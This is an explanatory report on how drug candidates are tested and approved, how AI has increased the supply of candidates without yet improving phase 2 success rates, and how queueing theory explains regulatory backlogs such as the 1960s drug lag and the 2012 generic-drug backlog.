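# When AI generates candidate therapies faster than regulators can verify them

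## How a drug candidate is tested and approved

Governments decide which medicines companies may sell, and for which diseases. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision. A company must show the FDA that a new medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Until then the medicine is a candidate, meaning a molecule or other therapy that has been proposed for testing in people but not yet shown to work. Artificial intelligence has made candidates cheaper to propose, but testing them in people still takes years. Even before AI, ideas were seldom scarce. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview about machine learning in biology, Mahajan said that the field rarely lacks interesting ideas at the start and that testing each one is enormously expensive.

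Verifying a drug candidate, which means establishing whether the claims about it are true, involves two different jobs. Hospitals produce the evidence in trials that companies pay for, giving the candidate to patients under controlled conditions and recording what happens. FDA staff then check that evidence by reading the results and rerunning the calculations, and decide whether the drug may go on sale. Speeding up the FDA's review does not shorten the trials, and if trials finish faster, FDA staff have more work to do.

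### From the laboratory to the first human trial

A company, or a contract laboratory it hires, first tests a candidate in cell cultures and animals to find out whether it is safe and promising enough to give to people. The company pays for this work, which commonly takes a few years.

Animal studies are a weak guide to what will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injury, found signs that human trials had followed in 20% of cases. Of the 83 drugs whose regulatory status the reviewers could trace, three were new drugs approved for the condition studied, and another 29 were approved for something else. These numbers cover only acute injury, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of treatment, such as antibiotics.

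To begin human trials, the company files an Investigational New Drug application (IND) containing the animal results, the manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it objects, it imposes a "clinical hold" until the company has dealt with the problem. Otherwise, the trial may start if an ethics board also agrees. According to the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first trial calls for, and could save 6 to 12 months by sending only what the rules require. In the same announcement, the agency proposed a pilot in which companies would prepare their INDs with academic medical centers or contract research firms and submit them in parts. The FDA launched the pilot in September, according to *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*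 (Wu, 2026).

### The three phases

Human testing runs in three phases. The company pays for all of them and is called the sponsor. Doctors at hospitals and clinics recruit and treat the patients, and a contract research firm often manages the work. Phase 3 usually includes the pivotal trials, whose results the company will submit as grounds for approval.

The participant numbers and trial lengths below are FDA figures, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The pass rates are the most recent full set and come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024). They are based on 10,954 development programs between 2014 and 2023, where each program is one drug for one disease.

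| Step | Question | People | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose is safe? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Does the evidence justify putting it on sale? | No new patients | A goal of 10 months, or 6 with priority, after the FDA accepts the application | 91.8% |

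Multiplying the four rates gives a candidate entering phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. Of 100 such candidates, about 47 reach phase 2, 13 reach phase 3 and 7 reach the FDA as applications. The other 93 drop out while companies and hospitals are still producing evidence, and fewer than one fails at the final review. The FDA also influences the earlier stages, because companies design their trials around what they expect it to demand and abandon candidates that would not meet those demands.

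A candidate that drops out may still be effective, because the company decides whether to continue, and Chancellor lists poor market prospects among the leading reasons for stopping. Companies used to treat phase 1 mainly as a safety check in healthy volunteers. Now they increasingly enroll patients and look for early signs of benefit, so they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials, and the phase 1 pass rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor is more concerned about phase 3, where the pass rate has also fallen and each failure costs far more. The odds also vary widely by disease, with 19.1% of candidates for blood disorders getting from phase 1 to approval, compared with 4.7% for cancer.

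Estimates of the overall success rate have fallen from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.6%, 7.9% and now 6.7%, but researchers dispute the method. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier figures came from small samples in industry-curated databases. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, argued that chaining phase-to-phase rates introduces its own biases, and instead counted how many drugs entered phase 1 at large companies and how many were approved. A fair reading is that between one in fifteen and one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. Success rates in the latest annual data were the same as a year earlier, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, so there is no sign yet of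 an industry-wide improvement.

Even the longest times in the table add up to less than eight years, but the median for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Part of the difference is the time needed to find patients for trials and, between trials, to analyze results, raise money and plan. The gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

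Developing a new drug takes a lot of work and money. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, counted 4,364 industry-sponsored trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025, a year in which companies launched 53 new active substances in the United States. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average cost of $704 million per new drug, within a range of estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion.

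### Application and review

After phase 3, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. Takeda, a Japanese drugmaker, has reached this stage with zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered partly with machine learning. One of its discoverers dates the discovery to 2020. In Takeda's two pivotal trials, about 70% of patients taking the drug had clear or nearly clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those given a placebo, a dummy pill. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

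An application contains the trial results patient by patient, the manufacturing process and the proposed label. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists review it, while inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. The review takes some months, and the company pays a fee that helps to fund it. The agency then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the reasons it cannot approve the application as it stands. The company may correct the faults and apply again. Some faults, such as a problem at a factory, take little work to correct. If the agency asks for another trial, the candidate goes back to clinical testing, the slow half of the process, and the company faces years of new work.

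In the European Union, experts from the national regulators assess the application as members of a European Medicines Agency committee and give an opinion. The European Commission then grants or refuses a license that is valid in every member state. The member states themselves give permission to run the trials.

### How a trial separates a drug from luck

Suppose 30 in 100 patients with a disease recover within three months without treatment. A company gives its drug candidate to 100 patients, and 44 recover. The drug may have helped, or the company may have happened to pick healthier people. To find out, the company enrolls 200 patients, and a computer randomly assigns half to the drug and half to a placebo. The placebo patients are the control group, whose recoveries show what would have happened without the drug. Random assignment, or randomization, stops doctors from steering healthier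 patients towards the new treatment, so any differences between the two groups at the outset are due to chance.

Statisticians then set a threshold that a drug with no effect would rarely reach by chance. By the usual convention, if 30 of the placebo patients recover, at least 44 of those on the drug must recover for the trial to count as positive. An inert pill meets a threshold of this kind about 2.5% of the time. This is the type I error rate, the probability that a test passes a candidate that does not work. If the drug does work and raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, the trial will come out positive about 83% of the time. This is the trial's power, the probability that a test passes a candidate that does work. Power falls quickly in smaller trials, to about 53% with 100 patients in all instead of 200. It also falls if the drug works less well than its makers hoped. With 200 patients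 and a true recovery rate of 40%, it is about 32%.

Planners have to guess the size of a treatment's benefit before they have measured it, and the guess can be too optimistic. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, a study of sample-size planning, followed 50 trials and found that half gave a positive result (10 of the 15 sponsored by industry and 15 of the 35 started by academic investigators). Some of the negative trials presumably tested treatments that do nothing, so the 50% is not a measure of statistical power, but it does mean that many trials end without a positive result.

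### The legal standard

Until 1962, American law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. FDA regulations issued in 1970 set out the acceptable kinds of control group, and the Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach in 1973. The statutory phrase does not mention randomization, but randomized trials became the normal way to meet the standard because randomization is the surest way to make two groups comparable. Other designs remain lawful, such as comparison with past patients when a disease runs a predictable course. How far to allow them is still disputed. *Docket commenters call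 for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes public comments that asked the FDA to reconsider its focus on randomized trials for rare diseases.

The word "investigations" is plural, and for decades the FDA generally took it to mean at least two positive trials. According to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*, the purpose was to guard against a single trial that succeeded by chance. An inert pill that passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 will pass two in a row only about 6 times in 10,000. A second trial adds expense, and it also makes a drug that works more likely to fail. In the example above, such a drug would pass both trials only 69% of the time, unless the company made them larger.

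The law has not required two trials since 1997, when Congress allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes. This evidence can come from animal models or other drugs of the same class, for example. Practice followed the change in law, and BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of 2020's 49 new medicines reached the market with one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies was one from 2017 onward.

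### One pivotal trial as the default

In December 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the agency would soon ask for a single pivotal trial for most products and would update its guidance within three to six months, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Prasad and Makary (2026) made the full case that February in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They argued that the two-trial rule suited a time when companies might be testing inert substances and biologists could explain little about why a drug should work. Today, they wrote, reviewers can also see whether a drug hits its target and shifts the relevant measurements in the body. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. Prasad and Makary added that reviewers have limited time and would do better to spend it on the design of one trial than on reading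 two. They reserved the right to ask for a second trial where a drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or indirect, or the first trial is flawed.

On chance alone, the case for a single trial is stronger than Prasad and Makary made it. A single trial of 400 patients, with a threshold strict enough that an inert drug would pass only 6 times in 10,000, would detect the effect of the drug in the example about 81% of the time. Two trials of 200 patients each, with the same combined protection against false positives, would detect it 69% of the time. But Prasad and Makary did not propose a stricter threshold for the single trial. If the threshold stays the same, an inert candidate's chance of passing its trials rises from 6 to 250 in 10,000, and the confirmatory evidence has to screen out the additional inert candidates. A second trial also protects against faults peculiar to the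 first, such as an unusual set of hospitals or an error in the data, which extra patients in the same trial would not reveal. Prasad and Makary reply that repeating a badly designed trial proves nothing, which is true but is not a reason to avoid repeating a good one.

It is unclear how firmly the policy stands. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reported that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) described the journal article on the policy as an opinion piece that signaled a new default. Makary had resigned by mid-May, according to AJMC's *5 Key Regulatory Shifts From Makary's Era at the FDA* (2026). In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that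 two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad, on engineered immune-cell therapies and on treatments for very rare diseases, were not FDA policy. As reported in Al-Faruque's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (2026), the exchange did not address the one-trial article. Industry is still planning around the policy. On December 3, 2026, a trade column, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, advised companies on how to stock and supply a trial that they might get to run only once.

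## What AI has changed in the supply of candidates

AI has shortened the work that comes before the first human trial. Most drugs act by attaching to a protein in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. Researchers use AI to search genetic and cell data for targets that may drive a disease, to design molecules that attach to them, and to predict whether a molecule will dissolve, reach the right tissue or damage the liver. Chemists then make and test only the most promising designs.

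The largest gains have come in designing molecules. Santoro (2026), an essay on the economics of AI drug discovery, noted that the biotech company Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, where older methods screened libraries of millions of compounds. Insilico Medicine says it can go from choosing a target to having a molecule ready for safety testing in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. The same work used to take four to six years. Companies tend to publicize their fastest projects, though. Researchers at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology reported that AI drug companies took a median of 6.5 years to go from founding to phase 1, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

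A ligand is a molecule that binds to a target, and very few ligands become drugs. A drug must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid affecting most other proteins, be safe enough to take and help the patient. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million biologically active ligands, while marketed drugs number only in the thousands. AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and cheap. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a molecule binds, but showing that it slows a disease requires a trial long enough for the disease to progress.

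### How many AI-designed drugs there are

There is no official list of drugs discovered with AI. Neither the FDA nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, classifies drugs this way, so every count depends on the definition used. The ASCO researchers counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs that 63 companies had brought into human trials. Sixty of the drugs had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed phase 2.

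Medspark, an industry tracker that IntuitionLabs cites, counted more than 173 AI drug programs in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials in 2023. Depending on which 2023 figure is right, the number has grown about sevenfold or about 2.6-fold.

The four drugs below are among the most closely watched, and AI played a different part in each.

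| Drug and company | Disease | What AI contributed | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to design a molecule for a known target | Awaiting an FDA decision |
| GB-0895 (Generate:Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Engineered the antibody | Phase 3 since December 2025, with about 1,600 patients planned across two trials |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Picked out the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 trial registered in July |
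| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Familial adenomatous polyposis, which causes precancerous polyps in the bowel | Matched an existing Takeda molecule to a new disease | Phase 1b/2, due to finish in 2027 |

Zasocitinib, which did far better than a placebo in its pivotal trials, is the closest to approval and the hardest to classify. AI did not find its target, an immune-signaling protein called TYK2. The FDA had approved another TYK2 drug, Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, in 2022. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics developed zasocitinib with Schrödinger, whose software relies heavily on physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. Some people count this as AI, and others consider it an advanced form of the computational chemistry that drug companies have used for decades. FDA approval would be good evidence about computer-aided design but very little evidence about whether AI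 can choose better targets.

No AI-discovered drug had won full FDA approval by the end of July 2026, according to the industry trackers that IntuitionLabs consulted.

### Whether they succeed more often

The best-known evidence, now more than two years old, comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which they considered normal for the industry. Santoro reports their estimate that, if phase 3 goes as it usually does, an AI-discovered drug would have a 9% to 18% chance of reaching the market, compared with 5% to 10% historically.

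Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, whereas phase 2 tests the idea that acting on the target will help the patient. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for difficult cancer targets, concludes that AI has improved the properties of molecules but has not yet made the underlying biology less uncertain. The phase 1 results could also reflect easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI companies have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing AI-designed drugs with conventional ones aimed at the same targets.

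The data have other weaknesses. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that the sample was small, that companies applied the "AI-discovered" label inconsistently, and that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, compared the 40% success rate in phase 2 with a current industry average of 29% and saw an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. That average is close to the 28% in the latest industry-wide figures, so the comparison is reasonable. But AI companies had completed just ten trials, as PitchBook noted, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 28%, with 80% power, would take about 115 completed phase 2 trials.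 The whole ASCO count has only slightly more drugs than that, and eight of them had completed phase 2.

Individual failures show that candidates can still prove ineffective or unsafe. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but did not sufficiently reduce itching or inflammation. Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for blood-vessel malformations in the brain, in 2025 after later data did not confirm an early sign of benefit. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug the same year after two patients died from treatment-related causes in phase 1, the stage where AI-designed molecules are thought to do best.

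### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the fullest test of AI drug discovery so far, because Insilico used AI to find the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as the target, and the company began human trials about 30 months later, in 2022, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*.

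In the phase 2a trial, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo.

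Those averages come from groups of 17 or 18 people. The 95% confidence interval for the drug group ran from a gain of 11 milliliters to a gain of 186, and for the placebo group from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. Calculated roughly from those ranges, the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance. The 60-milligram group also had the best result of the three drug groups, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect. *Precision oncology in the age of AI* (Yoo, 2026) described the result as a trend toward a slower decline that needed broader validation, which seems right, and the trend was a good reason to run a larger trial.

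Insilico registered that trial in July 2026. It plans to enroll about 320 patients in China and treat them with either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The estimated start date was August 30, so full results cannot arrive before late 2027 and may well take longer. Santoro expected the first AI-designed drugs to have faced their decisive test by the end of 2026, but this one will not have. When the results arrive, rentosertib will have been in human trials for at least five years, twice as long as Insilico took to get from the target to the first volunteer.

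### The dispute over phase 2

Bender, the drug-productivity researcher Jack Scannell, Shaywitz and others reviewed the field in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a Perspective in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery. They called the evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz points out that drug companies had already adopted genomics, recombinant proteins and high-throughput laboratory methods without an obvious rise in the industry's overall productivity.

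Bender and colleagues also modeled what would happen if AI improved speed, cost or the chance of success by the same amount at different stages of development. Raising the chance of success in clinical trials, especially around phase 2, made the most difference. The industry-wide pass rates show why. At those rates, 47 of every 100 candidates pass phase 1 and 7 win approval. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 85% and changed nothing else, 12 would win approval, but 85 would need phase 2 trials and 61 would fail them. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate instead, 13 would win approval, and the number needing phase 2 trials would stay at 47.

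Much of the work in AI is still on the earlier steps, where data are plentiful. Bender and colleagues argue that researchers should start from the decisions that matter most in the clinic and work backward to the measurements that could inform them. More data of the current kind may not help, because results from one type of cell at one concentration may reveal little about a patient, and even the same experiment can give different results when another laboratory repeats it.

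Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, agrees with much of this assessment but is more hopeful about a solution. She argues that AI has become good at making molecules, but that the targets are often wrong because scientists have measured so little of human biology. Researchers could measure how human cells and tissues respond to disturbances, then build models of particular diseases without modeling the whole body. According to Shaywitz, Koller expects this work to help companies choose better targets, find the patients most likely to respond and see sooner whether a drug is acting as intended.

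This could raise success rates, since candidates do substantially better in trials when there is strong evidence that their target drives the disease. It is harder to predict when enough useful data will exist. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners says that more data on cells and populations will eventually transform the industry, while the journalist and chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing data for machine learning, or whether it is possible at all. Better measurements are expensive to produce, and a company that pays for them may help its competitors. Shaywitz suggests that public funders and disease foundations may have to pay for some of the work.

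Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital, raised a more practical objection. Salehizadeh said AI may speed up statistics and the writing of FDA submissions, but it will do much less to open hundreds of trial sites and fill them with patients, which even a company with an excellent target has to do.

### More drugs for the same targets

Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who is generally optimistic about AI, argued in October 2026 that a surge of AI-designed drugs would lower the industry's productivity before raising it. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) sets out the argument. AI lets small teams do design work that once required a large company. But models learn from existing drugs and well-studied proteins, and Booth says they predict poorly beyond these. As a result, many of the new candidates are aimed at targets that many companies are already pursuing. Booth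 counted more than 100 programs worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programs each.

Other figures support the count but suggest that AI did not start the crowding. About a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug-target pairings in the industry's pipeline involve just 37 targets, or about 90 drugs per target, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026). The number of new targets that companies test each year fell from around 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. AI-discovered molecules made up only about 1% of drugs in clinical development in Jayatunga and colleagues' analysis, so most of this crowding must come from ordinary business caution. A company that copies a proven approach takes less risk with the biology, and cheaper design makes copying easier.

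Booth expects the extra candidates to compete for animal-safety laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients. Unlike laboratory capacity, the number of people with a particular disease can't be increased with more funding. If 100 drugs aimed at one target entered phase 1 and succeeded at average rates, about 13 would reach phase 3. At 300 to 3,000 participants each, those 13 would need about 4,000 to 39,000 people. Dozens of other candidates would already have used up patients in phase 2.

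Each later drug may also need a bigger trial than the first one did. If the first was the drug in the earlier example, which raised the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, 200 patients were usually enough to show that it worked. Once that drug is in use, doctors may be unwilling to give anyone a placebo, and insurers will want to know whether the new drug is better. If 55% of patients recover on the new drug, a trial comparing the two would need about 3,100 people to have 80% power.

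Booth accepts that patients may gain from the competition, because the best drug in a crowded class can be a real improvement on the first. Investors as a group would still earn less, since many of the other drugs would fail or sell poorly. Booth expects the strain to worsen for three to five years and then ease. Pearlman agrees that the pileup is coming but thinks crowding is a secondary cause. Pearlman argues that even if companies spread their candidates over many new targets, they would still have to show in phase 2 that each candidate helps patients. New targets might make that harder, because more of the biological ideas behind them would be wrong.

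### Where the extra candidates are

AI has greatly increased the number of molecules being designed, but it is only beginning to increase the number of drugs in human trials. Medspark's 173 AI programs amount to less than 3% of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development that IntuitionLabs cites from the 2024 analysis. The wider pipeline had outgrown approvals without much help from AI. *Uneven Frontiers*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, reports that the number of candidates has roughly doubled while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year.

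Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to design drugs with AI, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, the two largest investments in biotech that year (Jensen, 2026, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*). By the middle of the year it had not yet given a drug to a patient. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had promised trials by the end of 2025, and then by the end of 2026. Some money is now going to the later stages as well. Formation Bio raised $600 million in October to work on drug development, and AI has so far been much worse at this part, according to *Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck* (Primack, 2026).

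The FDA will first see the new candidates in requests to begin human trials. The heaviest load will then fall on the hospitals that run phase 2 trials and the limited number of patients who can join them. Unless AI also improves the odds of success in phase 2, most of the additional candidates will fail there, and the FDA will never receive an application to sell them.

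## Backlogs: arrivals, capacity and waiting time

The FDA and the hospitals that run trials can each finish a limited amount of work in a year. The arrival rate is the number of files an office receives in a year, and capacity is the number its staff could finish in that time if they never ran out of work. Utilization is the arrival rate divided by capacity, so an office that receives 90 files and could finish 100 has a utilization of 90%. An office has a backlog when files wait longer than it intends.

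An office with capacity to spare can still have a queue, because work does not arrive evenly. Twelve files may come one month and four the next, and some take far longer to review than others. Reviewers who run out of work in a quiet month can't save the idle hours for a busy one. The closer average arrivals are to capacity, the less spare time staff have to clear the queue.

### How long files wait

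Under Little's law, the average number of files in an office equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a file spends there, or L = λW. A University of Illinois (2018) lecture on queues credits the formal proof to J. D. C. Little in 1961. If an office receives 90 files a year and each stays four months, it will have about 30 files at any moment. The law holds regardless of the number of reviewers or the order in which they take files. The textbook chapter *Little's Law* points out that it is useful for rough estimates because two of the three numbers are often easy to find. In the chapter's example, a woman keeps about 160 bottles and acquires 96 a year, so an average bottle stays with her for 20 months.

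Predicting the wait from an office's capacity takes more assumptions. In the simplest model, a single team reviews one file at a time, files arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are very long. The average time in the office, including the review itself, is then W = 1/(capacity − arrivals). For an office that can finish 100 files a year, the formula gives these results:

| New files a year | Utilization | Average time in the office | Files in the office |
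|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.02 years (1 week) | 1 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 9 |
| 98 | 98% | 0.5 years (6 months) | 49 |
| 110 | 110% | Keeps rising | 10 more every year |

Going from 90 files to 98 adds 9% to the work and makes the average time five times as long. Hiring can shorten the time just as sharply. If 98 files arrive and capacity rises from 100 to 110, the average time falls from six months to one.

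At 110 files a year, the office has about 50 extra files after five years. If arrivals then drop back to 98, it can clear only two old files a year, so the backlog would take about 25 years to disappear. A backlog can therefore last long after its cause has ended, and clearing one quickly takes much more capacity than preventing it would have.

Reviewing an application for a new drug takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, or nearly four people working full time for a year, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. A drug regulator has many teams working in parallel, so the exact times in the table would not apply to the FDA. Long waits would still develop, but at a utilization closer to 100%.

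### Files that come back

So far we have assumed that each file needs only one review. But if reviewers find faults, the company may correct them and apply again, so the office has to review the same drug again. Suppose 80 new files arrive each year and a quarter of all the files reviewed come back. The 80 produce 20 returns, those 20 produce 5 more, and so on. The total number of reviews is arrivals/(1 − r), where r is the share that comes back, which gives about 107 a year. An office that can do 100 reviews a year is therefore overloaded, even though it receives only 80 new files.

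A quarter is a realistic share. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the FDA accepted 157 new applications for review and received 56 resubmissions, so returns made up about 26% of the total. A second review usually takes less work than the first, so the formula somewhat overstates the burden. The office in the example could solve its problem without hiring anyone if better files cut the share of returns from 25% to 15%. It would then have 94 reviews to do instead of 107, which is within its capacity.

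Returned applications also explain how a regulator can meet every deadline while a drug takes years to be approved. Ryoncil, a cell therapy made by Mesoblast, needed three rounds of review and 58.6 months to win approval. The FDA had the application for about 19 of those months and met its deadline in each round. Mesoblast had it for the other 39.

An office may fall behind because it has too few reviewers, because companies send it poor files, or because nobody is sure what a good file should contain. Hiring directly addresses only the shortage of reviewers. Poor files and unclear standards both lead the office to return more files, and unclear standards also lengthen each review because staff have to argue about what they want. The four backlogs below had different mixtures of these causes.

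### The American drug lag

After Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, new drugs reached patients later in the United States than in Britain, a delay people called the "drug lag". *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Among new drugs that became available in only one of the two countries, nearly four times as many were available in Britain as in the United States.

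The United States still lagged behind Britain in a later comparison, *The drug lag*, which covered 1977 to 1987. Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. Britain's average lead was about five years, compared with about two and a half for the United States. The lag was no shorter in the second half of the period than in the first.

The delay harmed patients, although the harm is hard to measure. An encyclopedia entry on Econlib, an economics website, reports Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sedatives because they had to wait five years longer than the British for nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill. British patients suffered more side effects from new drugs because approvals were faster, but these were a small part of the overall harm caused by medicines.

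The economist Sam Peltzman argued more broadly that the 1962 law had stopped many drugs from being developed at all. Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971. Peltzman used market conditions before the law to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, then blamed the law for the shortfall.

Critics pointed out that drug introductions had started falling before 1962. The FDA and others argued that scientists had already used up the easier research opportunities. Critics also argued that the thalidomide disaster would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing. Their other objection was that a simple count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough, so some of the missing drugs may have mattered little.

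These objections weaken Peltzman's estimate but don't refute it. Introductions of new drugs fell more sharply in the United States than elsewhere, which a worldwide shortage of ideas would not explain. The share of prescription-drug sales that came from new drugs also fell from 20% to 5.5%, which would be hard to explain if the missing drugs were all ones that few people wanted. The law probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but Peltzman was wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

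A rise in applications probably did not cause the lag, because companies were introducing far fewer drugs than in the 1950s. Each application took more work because it now had to prove effectiveness. The FDA also had to review again the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and it did not define acceptable evidence in regulations until 1970. The GAO, Congress's audit office, identified several causes of the lag in the late 1970s. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx more regulation or better therapies*, fixing most of them required better working practices at the FDA and in the industry, and only some required new laws or rules. Companies also contributed to the lag, because they needed time to produce the new evidence and could choose to apply in Britain first.

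The lasting remedy for the FDA's backlog was a 1992 law under which companies pay fees and the agency commits to deadlines. In fiscal 2025 the median time from application to approval was 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest.

### The generic-drug backlog of 2012

A generic is a cheaper copy of a drug whose patents no longer keep competitors out. Its maker has to show that it contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it in the same way, but does not have to repeat the large trials. This makes generic applications fairly cheap to produce, and by the 2000s companies were filing them faster than the FDA could review them. The 1992 fees did not cover generics.

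In March 2012 the FDA had more than 2,500 generic applications waiting and a median review time of about 31 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. A speaker in *Senate Hearing 114-730* put the backlog at 4,700 and the intended review time at 180 days. The 4,700 figure probably includes requests to change generics already on sale.

Little's law suggests that companies were submitting roughly 970 applications a year, given a queue of 2,500 and a wait of about 31 months. The estimate is crude because 31 months is a median and the queue was still growing. The FDA approved only 2,309 generics in the five fiscal years to 2012, or about 460 a year, which is less than half the estimated rate of submissions. Inspections added to the agency's work because more of the factories were now abroad.

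Congress introduced fees for generics in July 2012, including a one-time charge on every application already waiting. The Pink Sheet's *Backlog Backfire* reported that the number waiting rose substantially just before the deadline, although the FDA had expected many companies to withdraw their applications to avoid paying. Companies were presumably hurrying to file before the new charges began. Announcing a fee in advance can therefore lengthen the queue, even if the fee later discourages speculative applications.

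The FDA used the money to rebuild the program. Review time fell from 28 months for applications submitted in fiscal 2012 to about 14 months for those submitted in fiscal 2015, according to the GAO. FDA officials told Congress in early 2016 that the agency had acted on 84% of the generic applications in the original backlog and was ahead of schedule.

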